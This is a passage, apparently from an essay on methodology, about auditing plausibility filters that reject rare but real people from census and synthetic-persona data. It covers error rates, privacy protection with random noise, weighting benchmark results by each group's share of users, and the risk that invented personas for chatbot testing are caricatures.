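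These numbers apply to each group separately. If a group makes up 0.5% of a file, a random sample would need about 92,000 records to include 460 of its members, so the auditor has to look for them deliberately. Running the filter on a few thousand records takes little work, and most of the effort goes into finding people whose details somebody has verified.

The results also depend on where the filter will be used. If a share e of the incoming profiles is impossible, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly rejects a share f of the rest, then the share of its deletions that describe possible people is

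(1 − e)f / ((1 − e)f + ec)

Suppose an audit finds that a filter catches 80% of impossible profiles and wrongly rejects 2% of possible ones. If the profiles come from a program that combined attributes blindly, and 40% of them are impossible, about 4% of the deletions are mistakes. If the profiles are census rows and only 1% are impossible, 71% of the deletions are mistakes. The developer should keep the filter in the first case and probably drop it in the second.

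Publishing the rejected profiles lets outsiders find mistakes that the developer didn't think to test for. For real data, *Census Editing and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* calls for edit trails, which record what a program did to each form. It also notes that twins can have identical census entries apart from a sequence number, so a program that removes duplicates might delete a real child's record. With an edit trail, somebody can find that record and restore it.

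### Privacy

Statistical agencies have a good reason to hide rare people. Anyone who knows a 24-year-old widow who operates a crane could find her row in a published table and read her income. National Records of Scotland therefore alters census data, for instance by swapping the locations of some households. Other agencies withhold small counts, as Tennessee did with its marriage data.

Jackson and colleagues designed their synthetic school census with this risk in mind. Their simplest method replaces each count in the table with a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution whose average is the true count. A combination that only one pupil has would have a 37% chance of disappearing, a 37% chance of staying at one and a 26% chance of rising to two or more. Of the 119,917 combinations with a single pupil, about 44,000 would disappear.

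The method can also give empty cells, except structural zeros, a small chance of becoming occupied. If that chance is just large enough to keep the number of empty cells the same, Jackson and colleagues' formulas imply that only about 38% of the single-pupil combinations in the synthetic table would belong to a single real pupil, so an intruder who found one couldn't be confident that it described anyone.

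Adding random noise to protect privacy destroys a lot of information about rare people, but it doesn't systematically reduce their numbers. Some combinations of traits disappear and others grow, while the average count for each occupied cell stays the same. A plausibility filter that always rejects young widows removes them without adding anyone in their place. A developer can't defend such a filter as a privacy measure, since random noise can protect people without singling out those who seem odd.

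Privacy limits what an auditor can publish. The genuine records that a filter wrongly rejects may belong to the people who are easiest to identify, so an auditor should publish rejection rates rather than the records, and combine very small groups. Invented profiles carry much less risk, so a developer can usually publish them in full unless the generator has copied a real person's row.

### Distorted averages and invented people

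A test set that overrepresents rare people gives a misleading average unless the developer weights each group by its share of users. Suppose young widows are 0.1% of users but 100 of the 1,000 personas in a benchmark, and a chatbot fails 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. The unweighted failure rate is 12%, while the weighted rate is 10.02%.

Weighting reduces precision only slightly here, because the weighted average is about as precise as one from an ordinary sample of 900 people. The developer also gets 100 young widows to test instead of one. *Persona Generators* similarly argues that a developer who has covered the whole range can always resample it to match a particular population. But resampling requires knowing the population's proportions, and nobody knows those for attitudes to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

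The objection that invented rare people may be caricatures is harder to answer. A model asked for extremes may produce people who are extreme about everything. The former electrician with the score of 0.91 interprets every new situation through what automation has taken from people like him, while real unemployed electricians also think about other things. *Persona Generators* warns that forcing a model to cover all opinions can produce hostile or antisocial personas. It suggests applying safety filters to the short outlines before a model expands them, but those filters would also need an audit.

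Caricatures can still be useful for finding failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to an exaggerated young widow, the developer has found a fault worth fixing. Caricatures are much less useful for estimating how often real widows would get such advice or what they would want instead. *Persona Generators* itself recommends using synthetic personas alongside human participants, not in place of them. Recruiting people from rare groups is slow, and small studies leave a lot of uncertainty. If 40 real young widows talk to a chatbot and none of them gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.
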